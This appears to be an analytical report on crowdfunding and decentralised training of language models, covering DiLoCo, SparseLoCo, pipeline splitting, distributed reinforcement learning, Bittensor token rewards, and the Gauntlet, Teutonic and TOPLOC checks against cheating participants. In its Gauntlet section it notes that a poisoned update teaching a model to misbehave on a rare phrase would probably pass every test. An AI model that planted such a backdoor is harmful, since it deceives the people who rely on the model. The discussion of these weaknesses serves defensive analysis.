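Training it on 1 trillion tokens would take about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost about $7,600 on rented B200s, which one enthusiast could pay alone. It would cost even less on home computers, because their owners have already bought them. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 would need about 16,600 hours at 40% of its peak speed, and would use about $1,300 of electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a thousand volunteers shared the work, each would contribute about 17 hours and $1.30 of electricity, not counting the considerable time their machines would lose to communication.

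Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training Crowd-v1 on as many would cost about $270,000 at the B200 rate.

Home computers can together supply enormous processing power. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2020. But its work divides into pieces that one computer can finish alone, whereas machines training a single model have to keep exchanging results. Memory is another limit, because training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. Crowd-v1 therefore needs around 11 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. A model the size of Covenant-72B needs more than a terabyte, so volunteers could train it at home only by splitting it between many machines. The start-up Pluralis has tried this with volunteers on a smaller model.

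### Why image models suit small donors better

Hobbyists can improve an image model that somebody else has already trained for very little money. *Anima 2.9B*, a 2026 model for anime illustrations, was built from an existing 28-layer model by adding 12 layers, which began as copies of neighbouring layers. Its developer trained only the new layers, on 1.7 million images, first on a home PC and later on eight RTX 5080 gaming cards.

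This kind of work also produces useful results before it is finished. Chroma's developer released numbered versions throughout the training, and the finished base model was the 48th. Donors could look at the pictures, decide whether the model was improving and give a little more. They didn't need a refund threshold, because even a small gift bought some extra training. Tabarrok's theory is about things that are worthless until they are complete, like the dike. A language model trained from scratch is much closer to that, because people have little use for a half-trained one when they can download a finished one for free.

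Free models are probably the biggest obstacle to crowdfunding a language model. Donors care how much better the new model would be than the best one already available, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek give away models that cost far more than any crowd has raised. Most users would gain nothing by switching from a free model, and in that case even a dominant assurance contract raises very little. Unstable Diffusion's backers, by contrast, wanted images that the large companies refused to provide, and 867 of them were willing to pay about $65 each.

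## How can computers joined only by the internet train one model?

Computers that are far apart can train one model if they exchange much less data than ordinary training requires. Each can train its own copy for a while and then share compressed changes, as the peers behind Covenant-72B did. Or each can hold one part of the model and compress the results it passes on. In reinforcement learning, distant machines can generate the practice answers while chips elsewhere do the training. Of these three methods, sharing compressed changes has produced the largest finished model, but it needs powerful machines, and each additional copy helps less than the one before.

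### The size of the obstacle

Epoch AI worked out how long ordinary training would take over home connections for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. In batches of 63 million tokens, the training takes about 235,000 steps. The exchange after each step moves 671 billion numbers twice, once out and once back, at 32 bits each:

**2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days**

At 8 days per step, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters, a little fewer than CrowdGPT's Crowd-v1 has.

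Ordinary business connections would also be too slow. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated several sites training a 671-billion-parameter model, with each training step taking 20 seconds of computing. Keeping the chips busy even half the time would require links that carry 324 gigabits per second, about 5,400 times the speed of a home upload.

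### Exchanging changes less often

The copies do not have to agree after every step. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, they train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Every worker, which may be one machine or a whole cluster, starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text. These are the inner steps.
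3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δ = θ − θ(new), is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The workers average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared parameters. This is the outer step, and the next cycle starts from its result.

If one parameter starts at 1.00 and four workers end with 0.90, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.90, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.10, which average 0.10. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.90, the average of the four copies. DiLoCo also adds momentum, a running total of earlier averages, so the shared parameters move further when successive rounds move them in the same direction.

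Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers that exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of text and computing reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. One worker that did all the steps in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

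Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters.

DiLoCo alone is not enough to train a large model over a home connection, so the messages must also be made smaller. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, synchronizing every 100 steps cut the connection speed needed to keep chips busy half the time from 324 to 4.3 gigabits per second, which is still about 70 times a home upload speed.

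### Making each exchange smaller

Covenant-72B's peers used SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. It keeps DiLoCo's inner steps but sends only the largest changes, and it saves the rest for later. After computing its pseudo-gradient Δ, each peer does the following:

**a = β × e + Δ**

**s = Q(Top-k(a))**

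**e(new) = a − s**

All peers then make the same update to the shared parameters:

**θ(new) = θ − α × (average of the peers' s)**

Here *e* holds the changes that the peer has not yet sent, and it starts at zero. The peer multiplies *e* by β, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B, so that old leftovers gradually fade, then adds the result to the new changes. Top-k selects the *k* values furthest from zero, and *Q* quantises them, which means rounding them so that they take fewer bits. The peer sends the resulting message, *s*, and puts whatever selection and rounding removed back into *e*, a step called error feedback.

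Suppose a model has four parameters, a peer can send one value per round, and local training produces the changes 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 every time. In the first round, the peer sends 0.5 and stores the others. In the second round, it adds each new change to 0.95 times the stored one, so the second value becomes 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585. That is now the largest value, so the peer sends it. Without error feedback, the peer would send the first value every time and the other three parameters would never change.

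The multiplier α sets the size of the shared update. Lidin and colleagues kept it at 1 for most of the Covenant-72B run. When progress stalled late in training, they lowered it to 0.65, which helped.

#### How 32 bits become 0.22

The software divides the model's parameters into chunks of 4,096 and selects 64 values from each. For each selected value, the message has to give its size and its position in the chunk. The size takes 2 bits, because quantisation allows only four possible values. The position takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. The cost per parameter is therefore:

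**64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits**

That is 146 times smaller than the usual 32 bits. In theory the positions need only about 7.4 bits each, which would raise the ratio to about 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that packing them that tightly took too much processing. Because the peers also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent every change in full after every step.

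One message for a model with 72.7 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it takes about 4.4 minutes at 60 megabits per second, or 2.4 minutes at 110, the upload limit that Lidin and colleagues give. Downloading takes longer because each peer needs the messages of all the others. With 20 contributing peers, each downloads 38 gigabytes, which takes about ten minutes at the download limit they give, 500 megabits per second.

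These times do not fit the 70 seconds that Lidin and colleagues report for the whole exchange. At the stated speeds, the chips would also have been computing for only about 60% of the time, instead of the reported 94.5%. The paper may have written megabits where it meant megabytes. At 110 and 500 megabytes per second, eight times as fast, the transfers would take about a minute and a half, which is much closer to the reported time. The same change would bring the figures for an 8-billion-parameter model roughly into line. If the units were mixed up, the peers had connections far better than home broadband.

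#### What the compression costs

Sarfi and colleagues compared several methods by training a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using eight workers. DeMo, a method from the start-up Nous Research, sent a small selection of changes after every step, while DiLoCo and SparseLoCo exchanged changes every 15 steps. Each total below is the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

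| Method | Size of each message | Exchanges | Total sent per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When sending 3.12% of the values, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training and did better than DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much. At 0.78%, it did slightly worse than DiLoCo. Covenant-72B used a setting between these two, sending 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%.

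Sarfi and colleagues suggest that throwing away most of each message can improve on DiLoCo because the store of unsent changes does the same job as momentum, since both carry earlier changes forward. Removing DiLoCo's momentum raised its loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When each worker instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of it after every exchange, much as error feedback does, the loss was 2.761. Adding Top-k to DiLoCo while keeping its usual momentum worked badly.

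The largest model in their tests had 2 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B only with models that other developers had trained on different data, so the effect of compression on model quality at 72 billion parameters remains unknown.

Developers can also have machines keep training while they exchange changes. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes machines that apply the averaged changes late instead of stopping to wait for them. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes and then stopped for several minutes to exchange changes. Epoch AI estimates that overlapping training and exchange would have allowed a model about twice as large.

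### Why more copies help less

More computers can be put to use by training more copies of the model, but each copy learns from its own text without what the others have just learned. Charles and colleagues tested the effect by training models on a fixed amount of text with one, two, four or eight copies. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss rose from 2.317 with one copy to 2.351 with eight. Two copies can do as well as ordinary training or slightly better. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.086 with two copies, 2.090 with ordinary training and 2.096 with four copies.

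Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. To extend this to 10,000 copies, it assumes that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. There are about 4.43 such increases between 1 and 10,000:

**1.5^4.43 ≈ 6**

Ten thousand copies would therefore need about six times as much computing as one. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results gives somewhat higher multiples, about 1.6 for eight copies and almost 9 for 10,000.

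In the same data, the split hurts larger models less, an encouraging trend that both estimates leave out. By the fitted relation between model size and loss, eight copies take about 1.9 times the computing at 90 million parameters but only 1.3 times at 2.4 billion. If this continued, a model of Covenant-72B's size would need even less extra computing. But Charles and colleagues never tried more than eight copies, so a formula fitted to their results is weak evidence about 10,000.

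Douillard and colleagues tried 64 workers with a very small model. Each worker did a fixed amount of training, so 64 workers used four times as much computing as 16. The perplexity was 14.96 with 64 workers and 14.91 with 16, so the extra computing did not improve the model.

With a fixed amount of training data, adding peers also reduces the number of updates they can share. Each of Covenant-72B's peers processed about 393,000 tokens per step. Ten thousand such peers would process 3.9 billion tokens per step and use up the model's 1.1 trillion training tokens in 280 steps. They would share only about nine updates in that time, too few to expect a good model. To share more, the peers would have to take much smaller batches, which would leave them less computing to do between exchanges.

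Lastly, every peer needs enough memory for the whole model, which for Covenant-72B meant a machine with eight B200s. Cruz points out that one such machine could in principle train the model by itself, so the network only makes the job faster. At the pace worked out earlier, one machine would have needed almost four years, and an average of 17 cut that to about twelve weeks. This speedup is only available to people with very expensive hardware.

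### Splitting the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, so different computers can hold different layers. The first computer runs its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second, which runs its own layers and passes its results to the third, and so on. The last computer compares the model's predictions with the real text, and corrections then travel back along the chain. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism, and each computer's share of the layers is a stage. While one batch of text is at the last stage, others can be at earlier stages, so all the computers have work.

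No machine needs room for the whole model, but activations and corrections have to cross every link for every batch. A stage can't hold its results for 500 steps, because the next stage can't run without them.

Wider models make this easier. If a layer represents each token with *d* numbers, it sends *d* numbers for each token to the next stage. To calculate them, it multiplies by *d*-by-*d* grids of weights, which takes about *d*² operations per grid. A layer ten times as wide therefore sends ten times as much data but does a hundred times as much computing, so the connection is idle for a larger share of the time the chips spend on each batch. According to Epoch AI, Ryabinin and colleagues described this "square-cube law" in 2023 with SWARM, a system for running pipelines on unreliable computers.

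Width alone is not enough for ordinary connections, so developers also compress the activations. The start-up Pluralis does this in its Protocol Models by restricting what a layer may send. If each token has 4,000 numbers but training only allows combinations of 40 fixed patterns, the sender can transmit 40 amounts, one for each pattern, and the receiver can rebuild all 4,000 numbers exactly. According to Epoch AI, the method makes activations up to 100 times smaller, and Pluralis has used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

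#### IOTA and Orion-100B

Macrocosmos, the company where Cruz works, built its IOTA system on the same principle. The first version, in June 2025, was open to anyone and was meant to train a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages. Overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The team then rebuilt the software using small test models before attempting Orion-100B.

Orion-100B has 90 blocks of layers divided among 16 stages, with one GPU per stage and three copies of the whole chain. A narrow section at each boundary shrinks the activations 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At the median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, a transfer takes 0.02 seconds instead of 1.3. Each batch crosses 15 boundaries and its corrections cross them on the way back, so the transfers take 0.6 seconds in total instead of 39. Even at 60 megabits per second, each transfer would take 0.3 seconds.

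If a machine is slow or fails, the software can send a batch to another copy of the next stage. After about ten steps, the machines that hold the same stage average their parameters, as in DiLoCo. All 16 stages average at the same time, each for its own part of the model. Even so, each cycle took about 100 minutes of training and another 22 of averaging. Cruz calculates that averaging every 100 steps instead would raise the share of time spent training from 82% to 98%, with no expected loss of quality.

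Cruz describes the compression as lossless, but the run was too short to show that. Charles and colleagues use a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, which means a 100-billion-parameter model needs 2 trillion tokens. Orion-100B was trained on 1.1 billion, about 0.055% of that. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on 2 trillion tokens would take about seven years, so a full run would need many more machines. The project did succeed as a test of the system, which is how Cruz presents it.

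The claim that this is already a cheaper way to train is weaker. Cruz compares a chain of 16 A100 chips, at $20 an hour, with one of Covenant-72B's machines, which has eight B200 chips and costs $50 an hour. But the A100 is an older chip, with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The eight B200s can do 3.6 times as many operations per second as the 16 A100s, for 2.5 times the price. IOTA makes it much cheaper to take part, since one GPU costs $1.25 an hour, but it doesn't make the computing itself cheaper. That could change if the system could cope with interruptible machines, which cloud companies rent out at discounts of up to 90%.

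Splitting the model across GPUs reduces the problem of too many copies. Ten thousand GPUs in chains of 16 hold only 625 copies of the model. By Epoch AI's rule, training with 625 copies takes about 3.5 times as much computing as training with one, compared with six times for 10,000 copies.

### Training the parts separately

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method designed to avoid the constant traffic between stages. In ordinary training, an early layer can't adjust its parameters until the later layers have finished and sent back corrections. BlockTrain gives each block of layers a task it can learn alone. The block receives some text, along with its correct continuation with random noise added, and learns to remove the noise. Each block specialises in a different amount of noise. To generate text, the program starts with pure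 noise and runs it through the blocks in order, from the one trained on the most noise to the one trained on the least.

With too little noise, the correct answer was still visible in the input, and the blocks learned to copy it. They scored very well in training but failed completely when they had to start from pure noise.

After Toth and Oprisa corrected this, a small model that predicted Wikipedia text one byte at a time reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary model trained on the same text. It typically gave the correct byte a probability of 25.7%, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary model. But the blocks for that result all trained on a single GPU. The loss was higher with six GPUs in one machine, at 1.385, and higher still in a test over the public internet, at 1.811.

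Two other results suggest that the method will be hard to extend to many weak computers. Smaller blocks fit on smaller machines, but they learn less. In short tests with 12 layers in total, three blocks of four layers reached a loss of 2.196, while 12 blocks of one layer reached 2.728 (lower is better). In simulations, the model did as well as usual when 86% of updates arrived in time, but its quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did.

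Toth and Oprisa also report that a worker needs about 500 times less memory for its optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the parameters) than the full model would need. That figure can't apply to the model they tested, because a worker that trains one of three equal blocks saves at most about two-thirds of the memory. They ran a model with 75.8 billion parameters on three machines but did not train one of that size.

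### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better, because most of the work is generating answers, usually several per problem, which a program then scores. A computer that generates answers has to download the model, but it sends back only text.

An answer is far smaller than the model that generates it. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with about 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 64 gigabytes, which is a 17-minute download at 500 megabits per second. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, even at four bytes per token, and uploads in a fraction of a second on a home connection. Generating answers requires 64 gigabytes of memory for the weights plus some working space, while training requires about 512 gigabytes at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

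The machines that generate answers would waste a lot of time if they had to wait for new weights after every training step. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working with a version that is typically two to five steps old until the new one arrives. The answers then come from a slightly outdated model, so the training machines have to recalculate each answer's probability with the current weights.

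More than 800 machines generated answers for INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI. They used four times as much computing as the machines that did the training, or about 80% of the total. The share was high partly because the software discarded any group of attempts at a problem that all received the same score. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is no better answer to reinforce, so the generating machines have to try more problems.

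This method can improve a model but does not replace pretraining. QwQ-32B had already been pretrained, and pretraining is the stage in which computers can least avoid exchanging their changes to the model. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setting for INTELLECT-3, its next and larger reinforcement learning run.

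## How do crypto tokens pay strangers for training, and what stops them cheating?

When a network pays for training in crypto tokens, the money comes from whoever buys the tokens. The participants are strangers who earn more if they can get paid for doing less work, so the network also needs a low-compute way to tell useful work from fakes. Covenant-72B's developers used a blockchain network called Bittensor for payments and a scoring system called Gauntlet to check the work.

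### What the blockchain records

A blockchain stores its entries in blocks, each of which contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it. Many computers keep copies, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Bittensor adds a block about every 12 seconds. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) explains that Bittensor's blockchain records transfers, rewards, scores and stakes. A stake is a deposit of crypto tokens that gives a validator influence over who earns what.

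According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, Covenant-72B's peers stored their pseudo-gradients with Cloudflare, an ordinary cloud company, and posted the location and a reading key on the blockchain, which does not hold the model itself. Anyone can use the blockchain to look up who took part and what they earned, but it can't establish whether their work was any good, so validators have to judge that.

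### How Bittensor creates and divides crypto tokens

Bittensor's main token is TAO, and its supply is capped at 21 million. On 15 December 2025 the network cut the number it creates each day from 7,200 to 3,600 (Fortune, 2025). Bittensor is divided into subnets, which are separate markets for particular tasks such as translation, file storage or training. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3.

Each subnet has a crypto token of its own, and Subnet 3's is called SN3. Bittensor's *Emissions* sets out the rules. A young subnet creates up to one of its crypto tokens per block as rewards, or about 7,200 a day, and divides them as follows:

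- **41%, or 2,952 a day,** goes to the people who do the work, whom Bittensor calls miners.
- **41%, or 2,952 a day,** goes to validators and to people who add their own stake to a validator's.
- **18%, or 1,296 a day,** goes to the subnet's owner.

New TAO takes a different route. Most of it goes into pools, one for each subnet, where people exchange TAO for that subnet's crypto token. The rule for dividing it has changed several times. Until February 2025 the 64 largest validators decided. From November 2025 to June 2026 each subnet's share depended on how much TAO people moved into it and out of it. Since then the share has depended on price, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*:

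**share of new TAO = p × (1 − b) ÷ (the sum of p × (1 − b) for all subnets)**

Here *p* is the average recent price of the subnet's crypto token, and *b* is the fraction of miners' rewards that the subnet has held back. If there were two subnets with prices of 0.03 and 0.01 TAO, they would get 75% and 25%. If the first held back half of its miners' rewards, its share would fall to 60%.

### Turning rewards into rent

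A peer that has earned SN3 sells it to the pool for TAO, then sells the TAO for dollars on an exchange. In the simplest kind of pool, the amount of TAO multiplied by the amount of SN3 must stay the same after every trade. Suppose a pool holds 20,000 TAO and 1 million SN3, so one SN3 is worth 0.02 TAO. A peer that sells 10,000 SN3 gets 198 TAO, and the price drops by 2%. In a pool half that size, the same sale would lower the price by almost 4%.

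The TAO halving therefore affected miners indirectly. They still earned as many SN3 tokens as before, because SN3 has its own halving schedule, but the pool received less new TAO to absorb their sales.

### Who finally pays

The dollars come from people who buy TAO, most of whom presumably hope to sell it at a higher price. They are not paying for access to Covenant-72B, which anyone can download and use for free.

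Existing holders also pay, through dilution. Own Your Mind's *Bittensor Subnet Economics* compares emissions to a company paying its staff partly in new shares, which shrinks every other shareholder's stake. TokenRadar counted 2.97 million SN3 on 25 October 2025, six weeks after the Covenant-72B run began, and found no separate allocation to investors or the team. CoinMarketCap's *τemplar price* has since put the supply at 4.21 million. Someone who owned 1% of all SN3 in October and neither bought nor sold any would own 0.7% at that supply, not counting staking rewards. TAO holders are diluted too, because 3,600 new TAO a day adds about 12.5% a year to the 10.5 million that existed at the halving.

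New buyers and existing holders share the cost in proportions that depend on demand. If enough new buyers arrive, the price holds and they supply the money. Otherwise, miners' sales push the price down and existing holders bear the loss.

The owner's 18% share of emissions can also pay the engineers. AlphaGrowth's *τemplar & sn3 Token Crypto Analytics & User Data* has listed a price of $4.95 per SN3, which would make that share worth about $2.3 million a year. Donated chips and lent computers provide no comparable income for engineers.

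### A day's rewards against a day's costs

At Cruz's figure of about $50 an hour for a machine with eight B200s, 20 peers cost:

**20 × 24 × $50 = $24,000 a day**

Miners' income depends on the price of the SN3 token and on how much of their share the subnet pays out. During the Covenant-72B run, the subnet held back half of that share, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. That left 1,476 SN3 a day, so miners needed a price of about $16 per token to cover $24,000 a day.

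The same article allows an estimate of the token's price soon after the run ended in spring 2026. Subnet 3 was then holding a software contest whose leader received about 5% of the miners' share, worth roughly $5,000 a day. The full share must have been worth about $100,000 a day, which implies a price of around $34. AlphaGrowth's figure of $4.95 is 85% lower.

| Price of SN3 | Miners' full share, per day | Half of it, per day | Peers that half could pay for |
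|---|---|---|---|
| $34 | $100,000 | $50,000 | 42 |
| $16.26 | $48,000 | $24,000 | 20 |
| $4.95 | $14,600 | $7,300 | 6 |

At the lowest token price, most peers that rent their machines would lose money and leave. Each departure increases the rewards of those who stay, so the number of peers settles roughly where rewards match costs. With six peers, a run of Covenant-72B's size would take about 33 weeks instead of 12. Peers that own their chips might stay longer because they pay no rent, but they could also lease the chips to someone else.

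The GPU rental price matters as much as the price of SN3. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026. At that rate, 20 peers cost only $8,900 a day, and $7,300 would pay for 16 of them.

Covenant-72B attracted fewer peers than its developers had planned for. Training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, on a schedule that depends on how much text the peers will process. Lidin and colleagues had to pause this schedule for 13,500 steps to give the smaller group time to reach the target. They do not say whether low rewards kept people away.

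### Gauntlet: testing each contribution

Validators could check a peer's training by repeating it, but that would cost as much as the training itself. Gauntlet tests whether the result improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the calculation:

**score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β × Δ, D)**

*L* is the loss, θ is the current shared parameters, *D* is a small random sample of text, and Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient. The validator measures the loss, applies the peer's change scaled by a small factor β, and measures the loss again. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. If the loss rises, the score is negative.

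#### Persistent rankings

A peer's scores vary a lot from round to round even when it does nothing differently, and in the first full run a validator had time to test only five peers per round. But within a round, peers that had processed more text usually scored higher. Gauntlet therefore uses only the order of the scores to update each peer's rating, which carries over between rounds. It does this with OpenSkill, software that updates players' ratings after each multiplayer game.

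#### Catching copies

Every peer can download every other peer's pseudo-gradient, so one could submit another's work as its own. A peer could also register several accounts and send the same file from each. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text in every round. An honest peer's pseudo-gradient should improve the model more on that text than on random text. A copied one should improve it about equally on both, because it was computed from another peer's portion.

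The validator repeats this comparison and keeps a running average of the results, μ, scoring +1 when the assigned text improved more and −1 when the random text did. The average drifts towards 0.8 for a peer that passes nine comparisons in ten, and towards zero for a copier. Gauntlet multiplies each peer's rating by μ, so the copier loses most of its score.

Checks that need less computation cover many more peers. Each peer must submit on time, in the right format, and with a few sample parameters that show its copy of the model is up to date. Each failure cuts μ by a quarter, so five in a row remove about three-quarters of it.

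Gauntlet then subtracts the lowest score from each peer's score and squares the result before dividing the rewards. Suppose someone with ten GPUs could run either one peer that scores 10 points above the lowest or ten peers that each score 1 point above it. The single peer would count for 100 and the ten small ones for 10 in total, so splitting the GPUs among several peers would earn less.

#### Limiting the size of a change

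A single peer could still wreck the model by sending enormous numbers. To guard against this, the software in the Covenant-72B run scaled each pseudo-gradient relative to the median norm, where the norm measures the overall size of a change. If five submissions have norms of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 50, the median is 1, and the software shrinks the last one to match. The average would be 10.8, because a single attacker can raise it by sending a large submission.

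#### How well it works

The first full run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds without screening participants. In the first half, its loss fell faster than in an ordinary run with the same number of peers and the recommended amount of text. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the rewards led people to process more text or tune their software. This is plausible but uncertain, because validators see only the pseudo-gradients and must estimate how much text went into them. Covenant-72B's reported total of 1.1 trillion tokens is also an estimate for this reason.

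The designers also simulated a peer that processed twice as much text as usual, whose rating rose quickly, and one that had fallen three steps behind, whose rating fell. They did not simulate a determined attacker. They concede that one bad submission could do damage before the peer's rating falls, and that some malicious behaviour may go undetected. If a peer's change lowered the loss on ordinary text but also taught the model to misbehave in response to a rare phrase, it would probably pass every test described here.

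### Teutonic: beating the current champion

After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, Bittensor's founder, Jacob Steeves, replaced Gauntlet on Subnet 3 with a contest called Teutonic. Anyone can download the current best model, the "king", train it further by any method, and submit the result as a challenger. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, the king's owner receives the miners' entire share of emissions until a challenger beats it.

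dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the test. The king and the challenger predict the same passages of 2,048 tokens, and for each passage the software subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's. An identifier in the block that records the submission determines which passages they get, so contestants can't prepare for them.

A challenger might come out ahead because the passages happened to suit it. To allow for luck, the software uses a statistical method called the bootstrap:

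1. It draws a new set of passages at random from the ones it tested. The new set is the same size, so some passages appear more than once and others not at all.
2. It calculates the challenger's average improvement on that set.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times and finds the value that only 0.1% of the averages fall below.
4. The challenger wins if that value is above 0.0015.

Suppose the test uses 10,000 passages and the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.05 between passages. The average improvement then has a standard error of 0.0005, and the lower bound is about 3.1 standard errors below the average. A challenger with an average improvement of 0.0040 has a bound of 0.0025 and wins. One with an average of 0.0030 has a bound just under 0.0015 and loses, although it is probably better than the king.

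Teutonic's first full competition produced Teutonic-I, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. From 2 June to 10 August 2026, Teutonic ran 2,163 contests, which produced 203 winners. At a 0.1% error rate, luck should account for no more than about two of those wins. But dendriteholdings names the 191st winner, from 1 August, as the best, so the 12 later winners were not better overall. The organisers changed the mix of test text during the competition, and a model can improve on one mix while getting worse at something else.

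### Pooled work or a single winner

Gauntlet combines the work of many peers, while Teutonic keeps one contestant's work at a time. If ten people each train a challenger for a day and one wins, the model gains one day of training. The other nine challengers may have learned something useful, but their parameters are discarded. Nobody knows how much computing went into the 1,960 losing entries, because contestants don't report it.

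If the miners' share was 2,952 SN3 a day at $4.95, the 70-day contest would have paid out about $1.0 million, roughly the rental cost of Covenant-72B's final run. The average winning entry held the lead for just over eight hours and earned about $5,000. Fewer than one entry in ten won, so the average entry earned about $470, enough to rent an eight-B200 machine for nine and a half hours. Contestants who spent more than that per entry needed better than average odds to break even.

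Pooling wastes work too. Gauntlet excluded about 30% of submissions to Covenant-72B, some because they failed the tests and others because the run accepted at most 20 per round. The run's peers also had to stop and exchange data, which contestants never do.

Steeves helped to design Gauntlet but now calls it "limited". He thinks it forced everyone to use the same hardware and left little room for better data or methods. A contest rewards any improvement, however it is achieved, but each contestant must be able to train the whole model alone. Steeves wants to reach a trillion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they would take 16 terabytes of memory, or more than 80 B200s per contestant, so very few people could enter.

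### TOPLOC: checking outsourced answers

Reinforcement learning gives people another way to cheat, because someone whose computer generates practice answers could save money by running a smaller model than the developers asked for. Full cryptographic proof is far too slow to use as a check. One method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the faster check that Prime Intellect uses.

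TOPLOC takes the 128 largest activations (outputs) from the model's last layer every 32 tokens and packs them and their positions into a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all the activations would take about a thousand times as much space. TOPLOC uses the largest values because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, and rounding affects small values most.

A validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprint. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, since the validator can process all the tokens at once. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of its 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. In tests across different GPUs and software, honestly generated answers never had more than 28 mismatches. A secretly altered prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at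 least 125.

A cheat can get around TOPLOC by writing the answer with a small model and then running it through the large one to get the right activations. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) added a check for this in *INTELLECT-2*. The large model assigns low probabilities to many of the small model's words, which produces a recognisable pattern. Other checks stop a computer from ending its answers early or choosing easy problems.

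The validator can save time by checking a random sample of answers. If cheating saves 50 cents per batch and the validator inspects one batch in ten, the penalty for getting caught must exceed $5 to make honesty the better choice. TOPLOC still has trouble detecting subtle changes, such as a slightly fine-tuned model or 8-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit. It also depends on an honest validator. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect relied on a trusted validator and did the training itself on central machines.

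### What the rewards distort

Participants work for whatever the test measures. An earlier contest on Bittensor's Subnet 9 paid miners an estimated $5 million for models of up to 7 billion parameters, according to Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024). A miner already in first place earned nothing extra by publishing a better model, and so had a reason to hold it back. Macrocosmos also warned that a winner can sabotage rivals by rescaling some parameters so that the model still predicts well but breaks when a rival tries to train it further.

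If the minimum improvement needed to win is too low, people can copy the champion model, change it slightly and collect the reward. If it is too high, small but real improvements can't win, which encourages people to hoard them. Macrocosmos started with a minimum of 0.5% and tried 0.1% in a parallel contest.

Speculation can raise or lower a run's budget for reasons unrelated to the model. Good publicity can raise it; for example, TAO Daily credits Covenant-72B with a 90% rise in the price of TAO. That gives organisers a reason to favour impressive parameter counts over useful models. The rule introduced in June 2026 strengthens the effect, because a subnet with a higher price gets more new TAO in its pool.

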